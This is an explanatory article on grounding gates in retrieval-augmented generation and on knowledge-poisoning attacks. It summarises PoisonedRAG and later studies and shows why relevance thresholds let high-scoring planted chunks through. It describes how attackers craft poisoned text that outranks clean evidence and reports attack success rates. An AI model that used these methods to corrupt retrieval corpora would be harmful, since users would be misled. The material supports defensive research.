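# Grounding gates and high-scoring poisoned text in retrieval-augmented generation

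## How a grounding gate works and what a poisoned chunk is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document collection, instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity work roughly this way, as do many in-house assistants that answer from a company's own files. Sometimes the collection doesn't contain the answer, but a language model given unhelpful passages will often answer anyway. Many RAG systems therefore include a grounding gate, which is any rule that makes the system decline to answer, or drop passages, when the retrieved evidence looks too weak to support an answer.

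This rule gives limited protection against planted documents, though some people count it as a defence. A system that refuses to answer from poor evidence should be harder to fool, but a planted passage matters only if it is retrieved, and a retrieved passage usually looks like good evidence. The amount of protection depends on where the gate sits in the pipeline and what it measures.

### One question through the pipeline

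*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited paper on planted text in RAG, uses the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as its running example. The same question works equally well for tracing how a system answers when no text has been planted.

Before any question arrives, the operator cuts every document into chunks, which are passages short enough to index, score and retrieve on their own. For one test, Zou and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 chunks of 100 words each. In the running example, one chunk states that Sam Altman has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, and another that Tim Cook became chief executive of Apple in 2011.

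An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The lists are long. The embedding model in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) produces 384 numbers for any text. When the question comes in, the retriever embeds it too and compares its vector **q** with the vector **c** of each chunk. The outcome of that comparison is the relevance score, and two formulas for it are common, the dot product and cosine similarity:

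$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{c}=\sum_i q_i c_i \qquad\qquad \cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{c})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity divides out the lengths of the vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them and always lies between −1 and 1, while the dot product has no upper limit. For example, the chunk vectors (2, 4) and (4, 3) both have a dot product of 10 with the question vector (1, 2), but their cosines are 1.00 and 0.89 because only (2, 4) points in exactly the same direction as the question. Doubling every number in a chunk's vector doubles its dot product with the question but doesn't change its cosine. A cutoff such as 0.7 therefore has some meaning for cosine similarity, but it has none for the dot product until the operator has looked at real scores.

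The retriever sorts the chunks by score and returns the top *k*, with scores $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_k$. Zou and colleagues use *k* = 5 by default. The system then puts these chunks and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes its answer from them. If the chunk about Altman is in the top five, the prompt contains the information needed to answer the question.

Top-*k* retrieval only ranks chunks, so with *k* = 5 it returns five chunks whatever the collection contains. If the collection has nothing on OpenAI, the chunk about Tim Cook and Apple may well be among the five, because it is about a chief executive of a technology company.

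### Where a gate can sit

Gates exist because of that last case. A question is covered if the clean collection, before anyone has tampered with it, holds a chunk that passes the gate, and uncovered if it does not. The system should abstain on an uncovered question, meaning that it should give no answer. Designers have put the rule that triggers abstention at four different points.

Placing the gate directly after scoring requires no extra computation, because it uses the scores the system already has. The operator sets a relevance threshold τ, and the system passes on only the chunks with $s_i > \tau$. If no chunk passes, the system declines to answer. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) describes this as the usual design in many industrial systems and points to LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG applications.

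A second language model can instead judge the chunks before the answering model gets them. Some judges grade relevance, meaning whether a chunk is on the subject. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue for a stricter test, in which the context is sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. The chunk about Apple is arguably relevant to the question about OpenAI, but it is not sufficient. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly to 93% of 115 question-and-context pairs. The researchers had labelled this small set by hand and deliberately made it hard.

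In that definition, a "plausible" answer to a question about a birthplace must be a location, but it need not be the true one. Joren and colleagues state that a sufficient context may contain an incorrect answer, with good reason, since nobody has the true answer when the system must decide whether to reply. They do count contradictory context as insufficient, so a strict judge might decline if one chunk names Altman and another names Cook. That only helps when the correct chunk is in the top *k*.

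The simplest gate to install is a sentence in the prompt that tells the answering model to say so when the passages do not contain the answer. Zou and colleagues included such a sentence in the prompt for their attack experiments, telling the model to reply "I don't know", so their results were obtained with this gate in place.

Finally, a system can let the model write its answer and then check whether the retrieved chunks entail that it is the answer to the question. Joren and colleagues distinguish this entailment check, which needs a specific answer to test, from their own sufficiency test, which requires only that an answer exist. Cloud vendors also sell answer checks. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) object that such checks act on the output and do not address the integrity of the retrieved evidence.

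All of these gates target unsupported answers to questions the sources don't cover. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, strong models at the time, often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. But leading models also answered correctly 35–62% of the time on insufficient context, drawing on training or partial clues, so a gate that always declined in such cases would discard many correct answers. All four gates measure the fit between question, evidence and answer, and none checks who wrote a chunk or whether its claim is true.

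### The poisoned chunk and the attacker

A poisoned chunk is text that an attacker has placed in the collection to make the system give a target answer to a target question. In the running example, the target answer is "Tim Cook", and the poisoned chunk is a short, fluent passage that presents Cook as OpenAI's chief executive.

The attacker can add text to the collection but cannot change the retriever, the answering model or the prompt. In Zou and colleagues' version, the attacker also cannot read the collection or query the answering model. They distinguish a black-box setting, where the attacker has no access to the retriever, from a white-box setting, where the attacker can inspect its parameters. The white-box setting is plausible because many systems use a public retriever that anyone can download. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented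 Generation*, use the black-box setting and also assume that the attacker knows the correct answer, which the attacker can usually get by asking the system beforehand.

Adding text to a collection is often not hard, because the collection may draw on Wikipedia, forums or the open web. An insider can also add a file to a company's private store. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

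This threat model excludes some attacks on RAG, such as tampering with the retriever or extracting private records from the collection. Most of the research, however, has been on planting text before retrieval. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by the point at which the attacker first acts and puts 42 of them in this group. A few of those 42 try to make the system refuse to answer instead of giving a false answer. A prompt injection plants an instruction ("output the following"), while a poisoned chunk in the *PoisonedRAG* style plants a false fact, which a filter that looks for instructions will not detect.

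### Two conditions, and the starting figure

Researchers grade these attacks by attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. For target questions $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ with target answers $R_1,\dots,R_M$, a clean collection $D$ and a set of poisoned chunks $\Gamma$, it is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\big[\,\text{LLM}(Q_i,\;\text{top-}k(Q_i;\,D\cup\Gamma))=R_i\,\big],$$

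where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the system's answer matches the target and 0 otherwise.

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions on a poisoned chunk $P$ from this expression. The retrieval condition is that $P$ must be in the top *k* for its question, which is plainly necessary because a chunk outside the top *k* never reaches the answering model. The generation condition is that the model should give the target answer when $P$ is its only context. They call this necessary too, but it is closer to a good rule of thumb, on the reasoning that a chunk that can produce the target answer alone is more likely to produce it alongside other chunks.

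The comparison attacks each targeted only one of the two conditions. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries, texts that matched the question but made no claims filled every slot in the top five and produced the target answer on 3% of questions. Texts that stated the false answer but were not optimized for retrieval filled 48% of the slots and succeeded on 69% of questions. Texts built for both conditions filled 96% of the slots and succeeded on 97%. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from several passages, the false texts filled 99% of the slots without being optimized for retrieval, so a passage on the right subject may not need much help to rank well.

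With five poisoned chunks per question, in the black-box setting with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions (2.7 million clean texts), 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions (8.8 million). Across eight answering models, the rates ranged from 88% to 99%. Each figure is based on 100 questions with short factual answers. Using cosine similarity instead of the dot product as the score raised the PaLM 2 rates by only one or two points.

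This literature began with that figure, but the models behind it date from about 2023, even though Zou and colleagues published the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. More importantly, with five poisoned chunks and *k* = 5, the poison fills nearly the whole context and displaces most of the honest evidence. When Zou and colleagues let only one poisoned chunk into the five, black-box success fell to between 44% and 54%, depending on the benchmark. Retrieving more chunks also dilutes the poison, but it is unclear by how much. With fifty retrieved chunks and five poisoned ones, Zou and colleagues measured 41% success on HotpotQA. Bin Munir and colleagues measured 87% with the same two numbers, but they used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the answering model and their own sample of questions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation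 Knowledge* (2026) cites a separate reproduction in which success dropped as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. That is hard to reconcile with the high rates Zou and colleagues measured in collections of millions.

Later attacks need only one poisoned chunk. Zhang and colleagues argued that outnumbering the honest chunks takes many resources and is easy to notice, so they designed an attack in which a single text must outweigh the honest chunks retrieved with it. There are often few of these. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assess the top five chunks that an untampered system retrieved for each of 50 queries from Natural Questions, and for most queries fewer than three were truly relevant. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) also poison a single document. In *ToxicRAG*, the attack again succeeds only if the system retrieves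 the document and the model adopts its claim.

For a one-chunk attack it is natural to break the success rate into stages. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), another single-document attack, reports how often the planted document enters the top five separately from the overall rate. Adding a gate puts one more factor in the middle:

$$\text{ASR}\approx P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{passes the gate}\mid\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{target answer}\mid\text{retrieved and passed})$$

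A gate protects against poison only to the extent that the middle factor is well below 1. Because that factor is conditional on retrieval, it depends on how the gate treats planted chunks that have already outranked almost everything else in the collection. Rejecting clumsy chunks that would not have been retrieved doesn't lower it.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

To measure the middle factor, researchers treat a gate as a detector, a rule that sorts chunks into those to remove and those to keep. It can go wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of poisoned chunks that it lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of clean chunks that it wrongly removes. Suppose a detector gives every chunk a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and someone tries it on 100 poisoned and 900 clean chunks (the counts are invented):

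| Remove chunks scoring above | Poisoned removed | Poisoned let through | Clean removed | Clean kept | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 882 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 | 10% | 20% |

Both rows show the same detector at different cutoffs. Lowering the cutoff catches 30 more poisoned chunks but also flags 162 more clean ones. The operator has to choose one cutoff, and that cutoff and the two resulting error rates make up the operating point.

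The shares of poisoned chunks caught and clean chunks removed don't depend on how common poison is, but the number of clean chunks removed for each poisoned one caught does. In the invented test, one chunk in ten was poisoned. If only one in 10,000 retrieved chunks were poisoned, the cutoff of 0.8 would remove about 200 clean chunks and have a 60% chance of catching the poisoned one.

Abstention rules involve the same trade-off. In *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), raising the cutoff of a selective-answering rule from 0.05 to 0.30 with Llama 3.1 8B cut the share of questions answered from 84.0% to 74.3% and the error rate among those answered from 27.1% to 21.0%. Some signals don't offer a worthwhile trade-off. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, found no cutoff on the retrieval score that kept the good context and dropped the bad.

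AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance over all possible cutoffs. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Suppose two poisoned chunks get suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three clean chunks get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The poisoned chunk scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank negative items above positive ones. A rule that treats low relevance as suspicious would score below 0.5 if poisoned chunks tended to have higher relevance scores than clean ones. A detector with a high AUROC may still have no usable cutoff, because AUROC averages over cutoffs that no operator would choose.

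Holdcroft and colleagues tested relevance scores on the job that gates were built for, with no attacker involved. They used AUROC to measure how well the top score $s_1$ separated questions for which retrieval had found at least one relevant document from those for which it had found none. On BEIR, a set of ordinary semantic search tasks, two of the better retrievers reached about 0.75 and another only 0.58. On BRIGHT, where finding the right document takes some reasoning, all eleven retrievers fell between 0.52 and 0.61. The effect on answers was correspondingly small. A system that answered only the tenth of BRIGHT questions with the highest top scores got 65.8% of them right, compared with 63.5% for one that answered every question.

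## Why a relevance threshold lets successful poison through

Better retrievers might fix the weak separation that Holdcroft and colleagues measured between scores for covered and uncovered questions, but a relevance threshold would still not be a defence against poison. Even with perfect separation, the threshold would reject only low-scoring chunks, and a poisoned chunk that ranks high enough to be retrieved has a high score.

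### Adding a chunk cannot cause a refusal

The simplest gate uses only the highest score. Write $s(q,c)$ for the relevance score of chunk $c$ on question $q$, and

$$M(D)=\max_{c\in D}\, s(q,c)$$

for the highest score in the clean collection $D$. The system answers if $M(D)>\tau$ and declines otherwise. When an attacker adds a poisoned chunk $p$, the highest score becomes

$$M(D\cup\{p\})=\max\big(M(D),\,s(q,p)\big)\;\ge\;M(D).$$

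Adding a poisoned passage $p$ either raises the maximum score $M(D)$ or leaves it unchanged, so the system still answers any question it answered before. The attacker can only change the decision from a refusal to an answer, which happens exactly when $M(D)\le\tau<s(q,p)$.

A new chunk can't lower the second-highest score either, or the score at any other rank. So the result also covers every gate that only gets easier to pass as those scores rise, such as a rule that at least three chunks must exceed τ.

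Many gates also drop individual chunks. Suppose such a gate uses the same score as the retriever, and $p$ outranks a clean chunk $c$, so that $s(q,p)\ge s(q,c)$. Then $s(q,c)>\tau$ implies $s(q,p)>\tau$, so any τ that keeps the clean chunk also keeps the poisoned one.

The result about refusals also assumes that adding a chunk doesn't change the other chunks' scores. This is true for embedding retrievers, because each score depends only on the question and the chunk being scored. BM25, an older method based on matching words, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection, so each new chunk shifts every score a little. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, kept these statistics fixed at their values for the clean collection to measure the effect of the added documents alone. In a live index, adding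 five documents to one of their collections, which has 5,183, would presumably change the other scores very little.

Scores computed from ranks are an exception. Sung and colleagues combine two retrievers by reciprocal rank fusion, which adds up $1/(60+r)$ for a chunk's rank $r$ in each list. A clean chunk at the top of both lists scores 2/61, or 0.0328. If a planted chunk pushes it into second place in one list and ranks second to it in the other, both chunks score 0.0325, so the maximum falls. A relevance threshold makes little sense on such a score anyway, since the score depends on a chunk's ranks and not on how well the chunk matches the question.

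### Covered and uncovered questions

What the attacker gains depends on what the clean collection already holds. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.70.

| Question | Best clean chunk | Poisoned chunk | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 0.78 | 0.86 | Answers from the clean chunk | Answers, with both chunks in the prompt |
| Uncovered | 0.55 | 0.84 | Declines | Answers from the poisoned chunk |
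| Uncovered | 0.55 | 0.62 | Declines | Declines |

The gate does not affect the answer to the covered question, because both chunks pass it. The answer depends on which chunk the answering model relies on.

The outcome is worse when the corpus doesn't cover the question and the poisoned chunk scores 0.84. Before the attack, the gate correctly made the system decline to answer. Afterwards, the system gives the attacker's answer, and the model sees no legitimate chunk alongside the false one because the cutoff has dropped the chunk that scored 0.55.

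The gate helps in the last row, where the chunk that scored 0.62 would otherwise have ranked first and gone into the prompt. To get past the gate, the attacker has to write something that scores above 0.70. On a covered question, a per-chunk cutoff would drop the same weak chunk, but a gate that checks only the highest score would pass on the whole top five, including the weak chunk, because the clean chunk scored 0.78.

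To keep answering ordinary questions, the operator must set the threshold τ below the scores that good clean chunks usually get, so a planted chunk needs only to match the question as well as an ordinary clean one does. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the angle between medical questions and the five nearest clean chunks from a set of textbooks. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the average was 69–72° across five sets of questions, or a cosine of only 0.31–0.36. With MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical text, it was 41–53°, or a cosine of about 0.60–0.75. A threshold of 0.70 would therefore reject nearly everything in the Contriever system. Xian and colleagues conclude that an attacker can exploit the gap between questions and their clean chunks.

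In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted five false passages in the Natural Questions collection for a question about the number of episodes in the fourth season of the TV series *Chicago Fire*. The correct answer is 23, and the planted passages gave 24. Contriever scored the highest-scoring clean passage at 1.216 and the highest-scoring planted passage at 1.406 (these scores can't be cosines, since they exceed 1). With a threshold of 1.25, the system would have declined to answer on the clean collection and answered from planted text on the poisoned one.

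The top-ranked clean passage in that example is a footnote about television ratings, which doesn't help answer the question. With a threshold of 1.20, it would have passed and the question would have counted as covered. So even when a question counts as covered, the clean passages in the context may not contain the answer.

Results from Sung and colleagues give some idea of how often poisoned text is retrieved alongside relevant evidence. They planted five documents for each question in two BEIR collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, and checked whether their combined retriever's top ten results included a planted document and a document that human judges had labelled relevant. On SciFact, 54.7% of the attacked questions had both, and 45.3% had poison without relevant evidence. On NFCorpus, the figures were 54.5% and 36.5%. Before the attack, relevant evidence was already missing for 33.7% of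 SciFact questions and 37.8% of NFCorpus questions, so the attack caused only part of the shortage. The study used relevance labels and no grounding gate, so its two groups only approximate covered and uncovered questions. Its retriever was also fairly weak, and a better one would leave fewer questions without evidence.

### Raising the threshold

An operator worried about poison might make the gate stricter. In the covered question, the clean chunk scores 0.78 and the poisoned one 0.86, so raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 drops the clean chunk and keeps the poisoned one. The question is now uncovered, and the model has lost the text that might have led it to the right answer. A threshold high enough to stop the poison would also drop every clean chunk that scored lower than the poison.

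With more chunks, a cutoff can concentrate the poison. Suppose the top five contain two poisoned chunks at 0.86 and 0.84 and three clean chunks at 0.78, 0.72 and 0.66 (again invented):

| Threshold | Poisoned chunks left | Clean chunks left | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

A cutoff raises the poisoned share of the retrieved chunks whenever it removes a larger fraction of the clean chunks than of the poisoned ones. Not every cutoff does this. In the *Chicago Fire* example, four of the top ten passages were planted, but two of these scored below most of the clean ones. If we apply cutoffs to the scores that Su and colleagues list, a threshold just under 1.193 leaves six passages, two of them planted, so the share falls from 40% to 33%. A threshold of 1.20 leaves three passages, two of them planted, and a threshold of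 1.25 leaves two passages, both planted.

Su and colleagues kept one planted passage in the context and added more and more clean passages from the collection, but accuracy hardly improved. They hypothesise that the number of planted passages matters more than their share, at least when the context is short. If so, going from two planted passages in five to two in four does little damage, and the mild cutoff in the *Chicago Fire* example helped more than it would seem from the shares, because it removed two planted passages.

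But the clean passages in that test were simply the most similar ones in the collection, and many of them probably didn't contain the answer. When Su and colleagues instead added passages written to state the correct answer, accuracy consistently recovered. So a strict cutoff probably does the most harm when it drops the one chunk with the right answer, while dropping filler may do no harm. The answering models dated from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may handle conflicting passages differently.

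### What passing the gate says about a chunk

The same reasoning can be put in terms of probability. Let π be the share of candidate chunks that are poisoned, $a$ the share of poisoned candidates that pass the gate, and $b$ the share of clean candidates that pass. By Bayes' rule, the poisoned share among the chunks that pass is

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{passed})=\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)b}.$$

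Suppose that 2% of 10,000 candidate chunks are poisoned, and that 95% of the poisoned chunks and 40% of the clean ones pass the gate. Then 190 of the 200 poisoned chunks pass, along with 3,920 of the 9,800 clean ones, so the poisoned share of what passes is 190/4,110, or 4.6%. The gate removes only ten poisoned chunks but 5,880 clean ones, so a chunk that passes is more than twice as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random from the candidates. The poisoned share would stay at 2% if both kinds passed at the same rate, and it would fall only if poisoned chunks passed less often than clean ones.

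The 2% figure is too low for a question that an attacker has targeted. In the SciFact experiment, the five documents planted for a question made up 0.10% of the collection but took five of the ten places that the retriever returned, so their share rose 500-fold before any gate acted. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested several attacks on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents. Poison made up 1.5–2.3% of the collections but 9–75% of the retrieved candidates. With the invented pass rates above, a gate would raise 9% to 19% and 75% to 88%. Averaged over all user questions, the share of poison among candidates could be far below 2%, because most questions have no poison aimed at them.

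Kumar and Sahaym also set out what a gate against poison would have to estimate. Let $p$ now be the probability that a chunk is adversarial, given the evidence, and ρ the cost of admitting a poisoned chunk divided by the cost of blocking a clean one. A standard result in decision theory says to block the chunk when

$$p\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1+\rho}.$$

If admitting poison is 30 times as harmful as blocking a clean chunk, an operator should block any chunk whose chance of being poison is above 1/31, or 3.2%. In the illustration, that chance is 2% for a random candidate and 4.6% for a random chunk that has passed the relevance gate, so an operator with no other information should admit the first and block the second. Nobody would run a system that way, because it would answer only from the chunks that match worst. Passing the gate raises the chance of poison because the gate estimates whether a chunk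 matches the question, and a close match can be a reason to think that someone wrote the chunk for that question. Some defences therefore flag unusually high scores, as *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes. However, *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) cautions that a classifier using embeddings alone may confuse poison with relevant clean text.

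### Where the argument weakens

The algebra is certain, but its premises, such as the poison outranking the clean text, may not hold in a given system. With five planted passages per question, Su and colleagues found that one ranked first for 83–98% of HotpotQA questions, depending on the retriever, but for only 47–88% of Natural Questions. Where a clean chunk ranks first, an operator who knew where to set the cutoff could keep it and drop the poison. Results may also vary between collections. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* cites work by Thornton (2026) in which how well a poisoned text worked depended on the collection it entered.

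If the retriever ranks chunks by one score and the gate tests another, a top-ranked chunk can still fail the gate. Suppose the question vector is (1, 2), a clean chunk is at (2, 4) and a poisoned chunk is at (10, 5). The poisoned chunk has the higher dot product, 20 to 10, because its vector is long. Its cosine is only 0.80, against 1.00 for the clean chunk, so a gate that requires a cosine above 0.9 drops the poisoned chunk and keeps the clean one. A reranker, which is a second model that rescores the top candidates, or a language model used as a judge could also score the chunks differently from the retriever. How much this helps depends on whether the second score measures something the attacker has neglected. If it is another measure of relevance, a fluent passage about the right subject will probably score well on it too.

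A separate score also lets an attacker cause refusals. The gate scores only what the retriever returns, so planted chunks that fill all five places can push out a clean chunk that would have passed. If the gate then rejects all five, the system avoids giving a false answer but declines a question it used to answer. In the SciFact experiment, the share of questions with relevant evidence in the top ten fell from 66.3% to 54.7% under attack. Even a perfect filter applied after retrieval could not have recovered those nearly 12 points, because the relevant documents were no longer in the top ten.

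An operator could require the best chunk to beat the runner-up by some margin, say 0.10. Adding a chunk can then cause a refusal, because it can narrow the gap. If the corpus covers a question with clean chunks at 0.78 and 0.60, the margin is 0.18 and the system answers. Poison at 0.86 cuts the margin to 0.08, and the system declines. But if the corpus doesn't cover the question, and the poison scores 0.84 while the best clean chunk scores 0.55, the margin is 0.29 and the poison passes. A margin gate therefore blocks poison mainly when a clean chunk scores nearly as high. When none does, the gate would still catch an attacker who planted several near-identical chunks, since they would tie with one another, but not an attacker who planted only one.

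If a gate uses the average of the top five scores, adding a chunk still can't cause a refusal, because a new chunk enters the top five only by replacing one with a lower score. But averaging reduces the effect of a single chunk. Suppose the five best clean chunks for an uncovered question score 0.55, 0.54, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.49, an average of 0.52. One poisoned chunk at 0.84 raises the average to 0.59, and two raise it to 0.66. With a threshold of 0.70, the attacker needs three. Zou and colleagues planted five in their attack.

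Honest questions pay for this protection. If one clean chunk answers a question and scores 0.78, but the next four score 0.62, 0.60, 0.57 and 0.53, the average is 0.62 and the system declines. Such questions are probably common, given how few relevant chunks Zhang and colleagues found in a typical top five. (All the scores in these examples of margins and averages are invented.)

A planted chunk scores well because its writer knew roughly what users would ask. Sung and colleagues tested how much of the question an attacker has to know. On 162 long SciFact questions, planted documents containing two randomly chosen words from the question, about a fifth of its meaningful words, reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, about two fifths, they did so 89.5% of the time. On NFCorpus, documents with two words reached the top ten 84.8% of the time, but the questions there are so short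 that two words usually reveal most of the question. The study recorded ranks, not whether the documents would have cleared a threshold. A gate is most likely to block partial matches like these, which may rank in the top ten but score too low to pass.

Rewording a question offers little protection against poisoned documents. When Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase medical questions after the poison was in place, the planted document still ranked first or second about 80% of the time in most settings. They also had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might ask, and the attack succeeded on 92% of them. This evidence seems weaker because the planted documents were apparently built from the same 100 questions, so the test doesn't show what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong question.

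Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows users' questions, and say that most existing attacks weaken substantially without that knowledge. They studied systems that retrieve medical images with their reports. Chest X-rays look so alike that many genuine images lie close to any query, and a few planted ones generally can't displace them. Their own attack doesn't need the questions because it places altered images near the centres of the collection's natural clusters, so that one is likely to be close to whatever a user submits. With GPT-4o and one common retriever, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from an average of 90% with clean retrieval to 78% on one X-ray collection, but only from 38% to 37% on another.

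## Experiments on how high poisoned chunks score

The argument about thresholds assumes that a poisoned chunk outscores the clean chunks around it, and several groups have measured how often it does. For a single question, the number that matters is the score margin,

$$\Delta=\max_{p\in\Gamma}s(q,p)-\max_{c\in D}s(q,c),$$

which is the best poisoned score minus the best clean score. When Δ is positive, no threshold can keep a clean chunk and drop all the poison. When it is negative, a well-placed one can. Most studies report ranks instead of scores, but ranks give the sign of Δ, since poison ranks first exactly when Δ is positive (ties aside).

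### Why clean chunks are easy to beat

In the *Chicago Fire* example from Su and colleagues, the best planted passage scored 1.406 and the best clean passage scored 1.216, a margin of 0.19. That is almost five times the spread among the six clean passages in the top ten, which scored between 1.176 and 1.216. A language model wrote the four planted passages in the top ten from the same prompt, and all four gave the same false answer. Their scores still varied much more than those of the clean passages, from 1.183 to 1.406, but an attacker who plants several versions needs only one to score well.

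Xian and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why poisoned text can outscore other text. They planted documents that each contained a medical question followed by largely unrelated text, such as invented personal records or false answers to general-knowledge questions. They tried 225 combinations of medical collection, retriever, question set and added text. Depending on the combination, the planted document ranked first or second for 58–100% of the questions.

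One would expect unrelated text to pull the document away from the question. Xian and colleagues found that it mostly pushes the embedding sideways. Write $f$ for the embedding model and $q\oplus p$ for the question $q$ followed by some text $p$. Then

$$f(q\oplus p)\approx f(q)+v,\qquad v\cdot f(q)\approx 0,$$

so the added text contributes a vector $v$ at right angles to the question, and the dot product hardly changes:

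$$f(q)\cdot f(q\oplus p)\approx f(q)\cdot f(q)=\lVert f(q)\rVert^2.$$

They call this property orthogonal augmentation. In their measurements with Contriever, a question's dot product with itself averaged 2.95, and adding text changed it by 0.05–0.13. With MedCPT, the average was 88.8 and the change was 0.4–1.6. The change was smallest when the added text was least similar to the question.

Dividing the averages that Xian and colleagues report shows that the five nearest clean chunks had a dot product with the question that was 15–28% of the question's product with itself under Contriever, and 45–69% under MedCPT. (They describe the Contriever figure as under 25%, which holds for three of their five question sets.) A document that repeats the question starts close to 100%, so an attacker can lose some of that similarity by adding other text and still outscore the clean chunks.

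The derivation is for the dot product, and cosine similarity is less forgiving because $v$ makes the document's vector longer. Suppose the question is at (3, 0) and the planted document at (3, 3). The dot product is 9, exactly what the question scores with itself, but the cosine is only 0.71. In general the cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},\qquad r=\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert f(q)\rVert},$$

so it falls as the sideways push grows. Under Contriever, clean chunks lie about 70° from the question, and *r* would have to reach nearly 3 before the planted document scored as low as they do. Under MedCPT, where clean chunks are closer, an *r* of about 1 would be enough. The account therefore predicts that a short question followed by a lot of unrelated text is the hard case for an attacker, at least where the system uses cosine similarity.

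The retrieval rates fit this loosely. Xian and colleagues suspect that planted documents rank higher for longer questions because the added text changes the questions' overall meaning less. On MedQA, whose questions are mostly long case descriptions, the planted document ranked in the top two at least 95% of the time in every combination. On BioASQ, which has short research questions, Contriever ranked it in the top two only 58–64% of the time. The geometry applies most directly to documents that repeat the question word for word. A passage that restates the question in passing, like the one about *Chicago Fire*, presumably benefits less.

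### How often planted documents reach the top ten

Sung and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether planted documents get into the context. They used 623 questions, 300 from SciFact (scientific claims to check against research abstracts) and 323 from NFCorpus (questions about health and nutrition), and planted one, three or five documents for each. They measured exposure, the share of attacked questions for which at least one document planted for that question entered the top ten.

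They compared four retrievers. Besides BM25, they used latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older technique that compresses word counts into short vectors, here of 64 numbers, and a hybrid of the two. The fourth, BGE-small, is a small pretrained embedding model that scores by cosine similarity, and is the closest of the four to what a current RAG system would use. With five planted documents, each containing the full question followed by an injected instruction, exposure was:

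| Retriever | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| LSA | 100% | 82.4% |
| Hybrid | 100% | 91.0% |
| BGE-small | 100% | 98.8% |

When the planted documents contained only the question, BGE-small's exposure was 100% on both collections. Such a document is useless to an attacker, but the result shows that the question alone is enough to get a document retrieved. Adding the injected instruction did not change exposure on SciFact and lowered it slightly on NFCorpus, probably because the questions there are so short that the instruction made up most of the document.

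BGE-small was also a much better retriever than the hybrid on clean data. On SciFact its nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant documents near the top, was 0.713, compared with 0.465 for the hybrid. Five planted documents reduced BGE-small's score to 0.269. Retrieving clean documents better did not protect it here, which makes sense if its advantage is in recognising text that matches the question.

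Planting fewer documents barely lowered exposure. With the hybrid retriever, a single document reached the top ten for every SciFact question and for 88.9% of NFCorpus questions. What the extra documents mainly did was push out evidence. One planted document lowered the share of SciFact questions with relevant evidence in the top ten by less than 2 points, three lowered it by 7, and five by nearly 12. So an attacker who plants one document usually has to compete with whatever honest evidence was there already, while an attacker who plants five removes some of it. (Sung and colleagues ran BGE-small only with five.)

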